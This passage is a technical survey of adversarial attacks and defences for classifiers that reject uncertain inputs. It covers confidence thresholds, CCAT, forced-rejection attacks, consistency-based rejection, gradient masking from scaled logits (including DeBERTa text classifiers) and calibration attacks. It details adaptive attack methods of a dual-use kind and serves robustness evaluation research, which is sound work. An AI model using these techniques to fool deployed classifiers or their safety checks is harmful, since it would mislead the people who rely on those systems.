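The logarithm probably contributes little to the difference. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so both point in the same direction, and PGD with the ℓ∞ norm normally uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

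The separate runs are a more likely explanation. Suppose "truck" has the highest wrong-class probability at the start, but only "dog" can reach 0.9 within the radius. An attack on the leading wrong class may raise "truck" to a peak of 0.4 and stop there, while a separate run for "dog" could find the confident error. The new attack also benefits from more computation, taking about three times as many gradient steps per image as the one with backtracking.

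On SVHN, the result removes one of the main arguments for CCAT. At twice the training radius, Stutz and colleagues had measured an error of 53.1% for CCAT and 88.4% for half-and-half training. With all their attacks together, Chen and colleagues measured 94.5% for CCAT and 88.2% for standard adversarial training with a confidence threshold. On MNIST, CCAT kept its advantage. At radius 0.4, it failed on 24.5% of images, while the adversarially trained network failed on all of them. Chen and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so they did not test CCAT's reported advantage against ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 changes.

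### The 2023 re-evaluation

Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to other ways of rejecting inputs. For the rectified confidence of Pang and colleagues, they maximized the product of the wrong-class probability and the extra head's output, so the attack had to raise both. For a network with an extra class for rejected inputs, they maximized the probability of each class except the correct one and the extra one. They also ran AutoAttack against every method and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

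All the CIFAR-10 networks were small ResNet-20s. The thresholds again rejected about 5% of the clean images that each network classified correctly. The network with an extra class needs no threshold.

| Method | Clean images rejected | Robust error with detection, 8/255 | Robust error with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 89.5% |
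| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 51.3% | 84.8% |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 9.6% | 50.0% | 84.9% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 51.2% | 88.7% |
| Extra class for declining | 2.1% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 72.3% | 91.2% |

A confidence threshold lowered the failure rate of the adversarially trained network by 2.4 percentage points and that of TRADES by 1.3. At twice the training radius, the threshold raised both failure rates slightly because it stopped too few attacks to make up for the clean images it rejected. Confidence therefore gives only a little information about attacks within the training radius when the attacker targets the confidence signal.

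The threshold helps more with ordinary mistakes. For the adversarially trained network, it rejected 13.0% of clean images, and accuracy rose from 84.8% on all clean images to 90.6% on those it accepted. These published accuracies imply that the network would have misclassified about half of the rejected images.

The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. Chen and colleagues trained each network once and attacked 1,000 images, and plain confidence beat rectified confidence by only 12 of them. Pang and colleagues had found a small difference in favor of rectified confidence. CCAT's deficit of more than 20 points is too large to be due to chance.

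### Forcing a rejection

An attacker may also benefit when the classifier declines to answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign. The car may not be able to respond correctly, and a person may have to take over. An attacker who could do this to every sign would make the system useless without causing any wrong answers.

The attack is simple. It searches for the permitted change that makes the largest class probability as small as possible:

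$$\min_{d(x,\hat x)\le r}\;\max_i\,p_i(\hat x)$$

An attack on the confidence signal can succeed without changing the label. If the threshold is 0.9 and the network gives a photograph of a cat a confidence of 0.95 for "cat", the attack only has to lower that to 0.89.

Therefore, only strict thresholds are easy to abuse. With the threshold of 0.29 that Stutz and colleagues used for one adversarially trained network, the attacker would have to find an image for which the network splits its confidence among at least four classes.

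Robust error with detection ignores forced rejections, so a classifier could reject every picture with a single altered pixel and lose nothing. Chen and colleagues proposed the total robust loss instead:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\;\vee\;\mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x)=\bot\}\,\ell\big(d(x,\hat x)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

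The symbol ∨ means the larger of the two terms. The loss is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and ℓ(r) for rejecting an image that differs from the clean one by r. The function ℓ(r) equals 1 for a clean image (r = 0) and never increases with r.

They used two kinds of rejection loss. The step loss is 1 for changes up to a fraction α₀ of the radius and zero beyond it. The ramp loss is $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$, where $r$ is the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the radius. Suppose the radius is 8/255, and an attacker needs a change of at least 2/255 to get a photograph rejected and can never get a wrong answer accepted. The ramp loss on this photograph is 0.75 with t = 1 and 0.32 with t = 4.

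Since the right cost depends on the application, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. Let s(α) be the share of images on which the attacker can either get a wrong answer accepted within the full radius ε or force a rejection within the smaller radius αε. At α = 0 this is the robust error with detection. At α = 1 every rejection within the radius counts as a failure. Subtracting s(α) from 1 gives the robustness curve. For any cost that falls smoothly from 1 to 0, the total robust loss is a weighted average of s:

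$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell)=-\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,d\ell(\alpha\epsilon)$$

With the step cost, the loss is s(α₀), and with the ramp cost and t = 1, it is the unweighted average of s. For example, if s is 0.40 up to α = 0.5 and 0.60 beyond it, the ramp-cost loss is 0.50 for t = 1 and 0.45 for t = 2, which gives more weight to rejections after small changes.

The results for standard adversarial training fit the reasoning about lenient thresholds. With a confidence threshold, s was 0.500 at α = 0 and 0.501 at α = 0.1, and it averaged 0.515 over the whole curve. An attacker who aims for rejections therefore gains little, at least with thresholds that reject only about 5% of correct clean answers.

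### Why CCAT is easy to push into rejection

CCAT looks good on MNIST by the older measure. It rejected only 1.8% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection at radius 0.4 was 75.5%. But Chen and colleagues found that for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to make CCAT reject the image.

The training target predicts this. The MNIST network trained at radius 0.3 with ρ = 10, so for a change of 0.02 the correct label has a weight of

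$$\lambda=\Big(1-\frac{0.02}{0.3}\Big)^{10}\approx0.50$$

The target for the correct class is then 0.50 + 0.50/10, or about 0.55. Most clean digits probably have a confidence near 1, so a threshold that rejects only 1% of the correctly classified ones can easily be above 0.55. Stutz and colleagues' threshold was above 0.55 even on SVHN, where the digits are harder to read.

Other points on the curve support the explanation. The last column gives s for an attacker who can use a radius of 0.3 to cause wrong answers but only the smaller radius in the first column to cause rejections.

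| Largest change for a forced rejection | Training target for the correct class | Images on which the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.8% |
| 0.003 | 0.91 | 17.2% |
| 0.015 | 0.64 | 92.6% |
| 0.030 | 0.41 | 100.0% |

Forced rejections are rare when the target is 0.91 and very common once it has fallen to 0.64, as expected if the network roughly follows its targets and the threshold lies between these values.

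On CIFAR-10, the attacker forced the rejection of every image by changing pixel values by at most 0.4/255. This is less than half of one step in pixel value, so rounding to whole values would remove it. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file needs a full step, which is still too small for anyone to see.

CCAT's target confidence drops steeply as the change to the input grows, which makes correct answers easy to suppress. With ρ = 1, the MNIST target at a change of 0.02 would be 0.94 instead of 0.55, but on CIFAR-10 that setting let more wrong answers through.

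### Rejecting answers that are easy to change

Chen and colleagues proposed another signal, which is whether a small change to the incoming picture would alter the answer. They call the method consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It works with any adversarially trained network and needs no further training:

1. Classify the incoming picture x and note the label.
2. Starting from x itself, take a few PGD steps that raise the loss on that label, and stay within a small consistency radius around x. Call the result T(x).
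3. Classify T(x). If the label is still the same, return it. If not, reject x.

For CIFAR-10, the consistency check used ten steps of size 0.001 and a consistency radius of 0.0055 (1.4/255), and it rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images. Suppose an attack has moved a photograph of a cat 1/255 past the boundary into the "truck" region. The check can move the image back across the boundary, so the classifier rejects it. An attack that goes 2/255 past the boundary puts the image too far away for the check to move it back, so the classifier accepts "truck".

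Earlier work used the same principle. Laidlaw and Feizi used distance to the decision boundary as a baseline, and *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) counted the steps an attack needs to change an incoming image's label. On CIFAR-10, one of the paper's attacks needed an average of 65 steps for clean images and 14 for images that had already been attacked. With a cutoff of 35 steps, the method detected 93% of the attacked images and accepted about three quarters of the clean ones.

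The gap in stability between clean and attacked images depends on how far the attack goes past the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues estimated the smallest change that would alter an image's predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.39 for clean images, 0.27 for images from an attack that takes one large step, and 0.0005 for images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest possible change. An attacker can therefore make an attacked image almost as stable as a clean one by moving it deeper into the wrong region.

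Chen and colleagues' analysis takes this into account. They consider a perfect version of the check with a consistency radius of δε, where ε is the attacker's radius. With two classes, its failure rate s(α) is at most the ordinary robust error of the same network at radius

$$\epsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\;(1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

The first term covers forced rejections. The attacker only has to bring the picture within δε of the boundary, so a clean picture up to (α + δ)ε away is at risk. The second term covers accepted wrong answers. The attacked picture must lie at least δε past the boundary, so the attacker must cross it within the first (1 − δ)ε of the move. Setting α = 0 and δ = ½ gives the bound that Tramèr used for the converse of his theorem.

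In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ε is 8/255 and δε is 1.4/255. As long as forced rejections count only for changes of up to 5.2/255, the bound is the robust error at 6.6/255. The check should protect the network about as well as reducing the attacker's radius by 1.4/255 would.

The table compares this prediction with the published results. Every column but the last gives robust accuracy with detection. The last column, which does not come from the paper, gives the ordinary robust accuracy at the reduced radius, estimated by linear interpolation between the measured accuracies at radii of 0, 8/255 and 16/255.

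| Network and radius | No rejection | Confidence threshold | CPR | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 48.7% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 10.8% | 10.5% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 15.2% | 15.1% | 21.9% | 21.1% |

CPR reduced the adversarially trained network's robust error with detection to 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for a confidence threshold that rejects about as many correct clean answers. The gains are more believable because they are close to the estimates. If gradient masking had caused the attacks to fail, the measured accuracies could have been much higher than the theory suggests. The excess of two to three points at 8/255 may mean the attacks missed some errors, but the theorem gives only a lower bound on accuracy, so a perfect check could also exceed it.

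The agreement also shows that the defence is modest. It provides the equivalent of 1.4 steps in pixel value. A larger consistency radius would provide more protection but would also reject more clean images. Each prediction requires ten forward and backward passes through the network, plus two forward passes.

### Adaptive attacks on the consistency check

To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker needs a picture that the network misclassifies both before and after the check. For each wrong class j, Chen and colleagues maximize

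$$\log p_j(\hat x)+\log p_j\big(T(\hat x)\big)$$

T runs ten PGD steps and has no useful exact gradient, so the attack uses BPDA. BPDA suits this check because T changes the image by at most 1.4/255. T has no random start, so the attacker can predict exactly what the defender will compute.

This attack reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy with detection to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% for AutoAttack alone and 56.7% for all the attacks together. On SVHN, the gap between AutoAttack (64.2%) and all the attacks together (55.8%) was larger. Maximizing the wrong-class probability while ignoring the consistency check worked almost as well as the full attack on CIFAR-10, at 57.5%. An image that the network misclassifies with high confidence usually lies well past the decision boundary, so it tends to pass the check too.

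Three attacks were tested for forcing rejections. The first lowers the confidence on the submitted picture, the second lowers it both before and after the check, and the third looks for a class with a high probability before the check and a low one after it. The first attack worked best on CIFAR-10, but the third did much better on an MNIST network trained with TRADES.

On MNIST, attacks with changes of up to 0.3 left the TRADES network with a right answer on only 0.4% of images, mostly by forcing rejections. The consistency radius was 0.1, a third of the attacker's radius, so the attacker could exploit images far from the boundary. With the ramp cost and t = 1, the loss was 0.292, compared with 0.095 for the same network with a confidence threshold.

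The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10. If every rejection within 8/255 counts as a failure, the adversarially trained network with CPR is right on at most 44.4% of images, compared with 47.6% without rejection. CPR still helps when rejections are penalized less, and its loss was 0.464 with the ramp cost and t = 1.

Chen and colleagues penalize rejections lightly after a large change, reasoning that such pictures are hard to classify and that declining is often the best available response. That choice is open to question. A rejection interrupts the driver who has to take over from the car just as much after a large change to the sign as after a small one, and an attacker who wants rejections will use the whole radius. The last point of the robustness curve is the relevant one for that attacker, and CPR does worse there than having no rejection at all.

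### When stability adds to confidence

CPR did better than a confidence threshold on the same networks, so stability must contain some information that confidence lacks. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examined whether milder checks also add information. They altered each picture in six ways, including a two-degree rotation, slight blurring and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combines how often the label stayed the same with how little the confidence changed.

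On clean images, the score predicted errors less well than ordinary confidence. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, its average AUC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

An inequality suggests why. Let γ be the lead of the largest logit over the second largest, and let Δ be the vector of changes in all the logits when someone alters the picture. The label can change only if

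$$\gamma\le\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

To erase a lead of 3, for instance, the logits must move by at least 2.1 in total. Because the original output already shows the lead, stability can add information only if, among images with the same logits, the logits of misclassified images tend to move more. Kalita and Singh grouped clean images by their lead and found that the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.515, hardly better than chance.

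Under attack the order reversed, and consistency did better than confidence. They ran PGD on 14 public CIFAR-10 networks and measured how well each score separated clean images from attacked ones. At radius 2/255 the AUC was 0.83 for consistency and 0.37 for confidence. At 8/255 it was 0.73 and 0.02, so nearly every attacked image had higher confidence than a typical clean one. Noise also made the networks overconfident, though less than the attack did, and consistency then detected errors better than the logit lead did. But a detector that combined both signals gained almost nothing on noisy images when it was trained on other kinds of corruption.

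These networks apparently had ordinary training, since Kalita and Singh examined four of them more closely and PGD at 4/255 changed their answers on 98% of images. Adversarially trained networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so a consistency score has less to add. CPR may still add something because it looks for the worst small change instead of trying a few mild ones. Two pictures can both have a confidence of 0.6 while one is 1/255 from the nearest boundary and the other is 4/255 away, and only a search around each picture can reveal this difference.

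Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who knows about the score. The attack raises the loss on the correct label and adds a reward, with weight λ, for predictions that stay the same under the six alterations. At radius 4/255, the results on four of the networks were as follows.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that change the answer | AUC for detecting attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
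| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

They concluded that, with this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the prediction stable, but rarely both. In the middle row, however, most attacks still succeeded and detection was poor, which weakens this conclusion.

The attack's objective probably explains the last row. The reward for stability applies to whatever label the network currently predicts, which is normally the correct one at the start of an attack. With a weight of 5, making that label more stable can bring more reward than changing it. The attack then mostly produces correctly classified pictures that are even more stable than clean ones, which would explain both the 6% and the AUC far below 0.5. Chen and colleagues' attack on CPR avoids this conflict by first choosing a wrong class and then raising its probability both before and after the check. Kalita and Singh did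 not try this kind of attack.

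## When the scale of the logits hides weakness

An attack can also fail because of rounding. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so every picture keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But it does change the probabilities, and most attacks use these or their gradients to choose the next step. If the network's confidence is extremely high or extremely low, rounding can cause such attacks to find few adversarial examples, and the network looks robust although its labels are as easy to change as before.

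### How the gradient disappears

Suppose someone multiplies the logits by α before the softmax, which is the same as setting the temperature to 1/α. The cross-entropy loss for a picture with label y is then

$$L=-\alpha z_y+\log\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}$$

The first term has the derivative −α with respect to $z_y$ and zero with respect to the other logits. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_j$ is $\alpha e^{\alpha z_j}$ divided by the sum, which is $\alpha p_j$. Together they give

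$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\alpha\big(p_j-\mathbb{1}\{j=y\}\big)$$

When the true-class probability is close to 1, the other probabilities and every component of this gradient are close to 0. PGD with the ℓ∞ norm uses only the signs of the components, so small values alone don't weaken the attack, but it stalls when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

A model might give a photograph of a cat the logits 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". The table shows the gradient as a computer would store it in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for neural networks.

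| | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled logits | 4, 2, 0 | 40, 20, 0 | 400, 200, 0 |
| Exact probability of "dog" | 0.117 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Gradient for "cat" | −0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for "dog" | 0.117 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for "ship" | 0.016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0 |

The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so at α = 100 the probability of "dog" becomes zero and the probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1. The gradient with respect to every pixel is then also zero, so PGD stays where it started. A random start helps only if it lands where the two largest original logits are within about 1.03 of each other. In 64-bit arithmetic, the gradient component for "dog" would be nonzero and PGD would move again.

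An attack that raises the logarithm of a chosen wrong class's probability avoids this problem. For "dog", its gradient at α = 100 is +100 for the "dog" logit and −100 for the "cat" logit, if the software computes the logarithm directly from the logits. An attack that raises the probability itself still has the problem, because its gradient contains the vanishing probability as a factor. At ordinary scales both attacks change the input in the same direction, but only the first changes it when the network is extremely confident.

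### Defensive distillation and a loss that ignores scale

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, produced large logits by design. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1, which *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes as a way to increase the network's confidence.

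Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested the defence on handwritten digits at a temperature of 100. Training divides the logits by 100, so the network needs logits about 100 times larger to give sensible probabilities. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. An existing attack that changes a few pixels produced a chosen wrong label on the distilled network only 0.45% of the time.

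This attack used the gradients of the logits, so they did not vanish. It failed because it treated changes in all the logits as equally important, even for classes that had no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner used the gradient of the softmax output instead, and divided the logits by 100 to keep it from vanishing. With a simpler rule for choosing pixels, the new attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% of images on an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection.

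The same problem later appeared in a CIFAR-10 network that nobody had designed to have large logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack, reports 81.3% accuracy for it on clean images, 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, and 40.2% under AutoAttack. The paper proposes a replacement for cross-entropy, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

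$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_w-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_w$ is the largest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. For the photograph of the cat, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5 at α = 1 and −200/400 = −0.5 at α = 100. It becomes positive only when the label changes. The older Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, also avoids the softmax, but its value grows with α. In the paper's tests, the Carlini-Wagner loss left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on some networks, and never more than 5 points less. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't test a classifier that only answers yes or no.

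### Logits that are too small

With very small logits, the gradient carries less information, though it does not vanish. At α = 0.1, the cat photograph has probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.33 for "dog" and 0.27 for "ship". The attack raises "dog" and "ship" with almost equal weights, although "dog" is much closer to overtaking "cat". At α = 1, "dog" gets 88% of the weight on the two wrong classes.

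An attack that stops at a fixed confidence fails more completely. Wu and colleagues counted errors with a confidence of at least 0.9. If a defender divided a network's logits by 1,000, the search would probably find no such errors, and the network would have perfect separation at that level even though every adversarial example still worked. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 would make nearly every error count as confident. The number of confident errors therefore means little without knowing how confident the network is when it is right.

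Small logits may explain the results of GAIRAT, the method proposed in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). GAIRAT counts how many PGD steps it takes to change each training image's predicted label, and gives more weight in the loss to images that need fewer steps. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training.

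In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack with the logits multiplied by 10. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9%. On the network with standard adversarial training, the same change weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 52.6%. Running PGD for 200 small steps had hardly changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack would not have exposed the weakness.

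Multiplying GAIRAT's logits by 10 probably strengthens the attack because GAIRAT gives many images so little weight that their logits stay small, and the larger scale directs the attack at the strongest wrong class. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that GAIRAT's accuracy drops significantly under the Carlini-Wagner attack, as one would expect if the cross-entropy attack had been pushing in a poor direction. Hitaj and colleagues instead thought that scaling up the logits restores vanished gradients, citing the AutoAttack paper. But in that paper's experiment the evaluators divided the logits, and multiplying them makes zero gradients more common.

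*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tried scaling factors from 0.1 to 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and another method, MAIL, tended to fall as the factor grew. Against the paper's own training method, the scaling attack was weaker than AutoAttack, so it cannot replace a full set of attacks.

### Text classifiers that only looked robust

In the most thorough study of this effect, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used four attacks: BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which changes letters.

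The researchers first deliberately miscalibrated an ordinary model by changing its temperature after training. Its average confidence on clean reviews was 97.1%. A low temperature raised this to 99.98%, and a high one lowered it to 50.00007%, barely above the minimum for two classes. The predicted labels stayed the same, so any apparent gain in robustness could not be real.

Other models became overconfident by accident. Training with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method, produced an average confidence of 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced this to gradient normalization, which rescales every training update to the same length. Without normalization, the average confidence was 96.98%. Adding it to ordinary training raised confidence to 99.96%. A likely reason is that updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, while normalized updates keep pushing the logits apart.

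The table gives accuracy under each attack in percent, before and after the attacker adjusted the temperature.

| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, made underconfident | 31.2 → 31.4 | 21.0 → 17.8 | 25.2 → 20.9 | 32.2 → 22.0 |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 37.7 → 31.4 | 54.4 → 17.8 | 59.3 → 20.5 | 65.6 → 21.6 |
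| DDi-AT | 39.2 → 31.8 | 56.5 → 18.4 | 61.1 → 23.1 | 66.7 → 22.9 |
| PGD training with normalization | 39.9 → 33.7 | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 | 67.0 → 25.7 |

High confidence roughly tripled the model's apparent accuracy under three of the four attacks. The illusion of robustness was stronger when classifying news articles into four categories, where the overconfident model kept 88.2% accuracy under DeepWordBug, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary model. Both models scored about 94% on clean articles.

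These attacks fail because they can no longer identify which words matter. TextFooler and PWWS rank the words of a review by their influence on the output and change the most influential ones first. The rankings for the ordinary and the overconfident model had an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two classes, a temperature can't reorder probabilities in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably causes the difference. The underconfident model has a similar problem. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The model's average confidence is only about twelve of these steps above one half, so many different words would appear to have exactly the same effect.

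To remove the illusion, the attacker divides the logits by a new temperature, attacks this rescaled copy, and submits the resulting text to the original model. Any text that changes the copy's label also changes the original's. Raina and colleagues first chose the temperature by temperature scaling on held-out reviews. This was enough for the overconfident models but failed on the underconfident one, whose average confidence remained at 50.00004% after calibration. For that model, they searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on held-out reviews, and the table gives the result of this search.

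An evaluator who relied on transferred attacks would still have overestimated DDi-AT's robustness. On texts that fooled the ordinary model, DDi-AT's accuracy was 49% to 52%, more than twice its accuracy under most attacks after calibration.

### A training temperature with a real benefit

Raina and colleagues also found a way to use temperature that passed their own test, in which they calibrated every model before attacking it. They divided the logits by 200 during training and then used the model at a temperature of 1, as in defensive distillation but without a second network.

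| Training temperature | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| 200 | 87.6% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| 2,000 | 86.4% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.8% |

A temperature of 200 also helped adversarially trained models, except against an attack whose examples had been in the training data. Accuracy against that attack fell from 37.4% to 36.4%.

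They suggest that training at a high temperature spreads the model's logits further apart, so an attacker has to move them further. This can't be the whole explanation, because calibration shrinks all the logits again, which would have removed the gain if training had only made them larger. The training must also have changed the boundary between the classes, but they leave the reason to future work. The benefit also depends on the data. On the news articles, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

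### A case from 2025

More recently, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) used a similar method on image classifiers, without the calibration test, in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at various temperatures, without adversarial training, and attacked them at a temperature of 1 and a radius of 8/255.

| Training temperature | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
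|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

They present this as robustness to untargeted attacks, arguing that high temperatures leave all the wrong classes about equally far away, so PGD has no clear direction. But 94.3% is 19 points above the best model on RobustBench, and vanishing gradients would explain the results better. Accuracy jumps from almost nothing to 91% between temperatures of 10 and 30, as one would expect once the logits are large enough for gradients to round to zero. PGD also hardly changed the logits in their high-temperature examples.

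Xuan and colleagues concede that targeted attacks succeed, which fits the gradient formulas above. They do not report results for DLR, which they regard as a targeted attack. Even the accuracies under the Carlini-Wagner attack are probably too high. On the network trained at temperature 1, accuracy was 19.2% under that attack but zero under PGD, so the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on many inputs that PGD could break.

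They also tried adversarial training with a high temperature only on the loss for clean images. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%. We can't tell how much of this gain is real without a test at other temperatures or with another loss.

### Retesting at several scales

Anyone who claims that a confidence-based defence is robust should therefore repeat the attacks over a wide range of temperatures, such as 0.01 to 100, and with at least one loss that does not depend on scale. The evaluator must rescale the logits only during the search, then run the original network on each picture and apply the rejection threshold to the network's original confidence, because with more than two classes a new temperature can change which pictures pass.

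One can also build the rescaling into the loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier loss, MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest before computing the cross-entropy. The logits 4, 2, 0 and 400, 200, 0 both become 2, 1, 0, so scaling up the logits doesn't make the gradient vanish for lack of precision. The attack treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Unlike DLR, MIFPE also works with two classes. However, attacks that compare the probabilities of many altered texts need one fixed temperature for all candidates, because with two classes MIFPE would give every text the same confidence.

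The new version, T-MIFPE, multiplies the rescaled logits by a factor recomputed at every step to keep the rounding error small relative to the gradient. On the CIFAR-10 network with vanishing gradients, a 100-step attack left 79.1% accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.1% with T-MIFPE, close to AutoAttack's 39.8%. On 13 other CIFAR-10 networks, the accuracies measured with cross-entropy were only 1 to 3.5 points above AutoAttack's, and those measured with T-MIFPE were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's.

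Yu and colleagues also attribute these smaller gaps to rounding. But most adversarially trained networks are not confident enough for rounding to cause them, so the new loss probably helps there by concentrating the attack on the strongest wrong class. T-MIFPE can also miss adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. On a network trained to maximize each image's distance from the decision boundary, it left accuracy at 47.1%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.8%.

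## Attacks on calibration and guarantees against them

An attacker can also change only the classifier's confidence and leave every predicted label as it is. Monitoring accuracy won't reveal such a calibration attack, but it can cause a rule that relies on confidence to reject correct answers, or to accept the classifier's ordinary mistakes by raising their confidence above the threshold.

### How the attacks work

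Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe a simple version of their attack that needs only one gradient per image. The attacker, who must know the correct labels, computes how each pixel value affects the confidence in the predicted label. The attacker then moves every value by a small fixed amount, in the direction that lowers the confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If a step changes the predicted label, the attacker tries a smaller one, and gives up on the image if none works.

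Suppose a classifier gets nine pictures right with confidences between 0.65 and 0.95, and one wrong with a confidence of 0.55. A threshold of 0.6 rejects only the mistake. If an attack lowers the 0.65 to 0.58 and raises the 0.55 to 0.62, the same threshold rejects a right answer and accepts the mistake. The attack doesn't have to move either picture across a decision boundary, so it can make smaller changes than an ordinary attack.

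When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, with the largest perturbations they tried, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong. A perfect attack would make the model more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, so a user who accepted only the most confident 22% of answers would see nothing but errors. The attack also worked on ensembles of networks and on SelectiveNet, which learns when to decline to answer.

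*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four variants. The underconfidence attack reduces the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack raises the predicted class's probability. The maximum miscalibration attack, like Galil and El-Yaniv's, applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones. The random confidence attack moves each image's confidence towards a randomly chosen target. The table shows the results of Square-based attacks on a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

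| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 |

The overconfidence attack does little harm by this measure. If every confidence is 1, the ECE equals the error rate, which is only 12% here. For maximum miscalibration, the theoretical limit is much higher. Let q be the accuracy and K the number of classes. If every right answer fell to a confidence of 1/K and every wrong one rose to 1, the ECE would be

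$$q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK$$

or 0.99 for this network. An attack that only shrinks the lead over the runner-up tends to stop near a tie between two classes, where each has a probability of at most one half. With right answers at 0.5 and wrong ones at 1, the ECE would be 0.56, which is close to the measured value.

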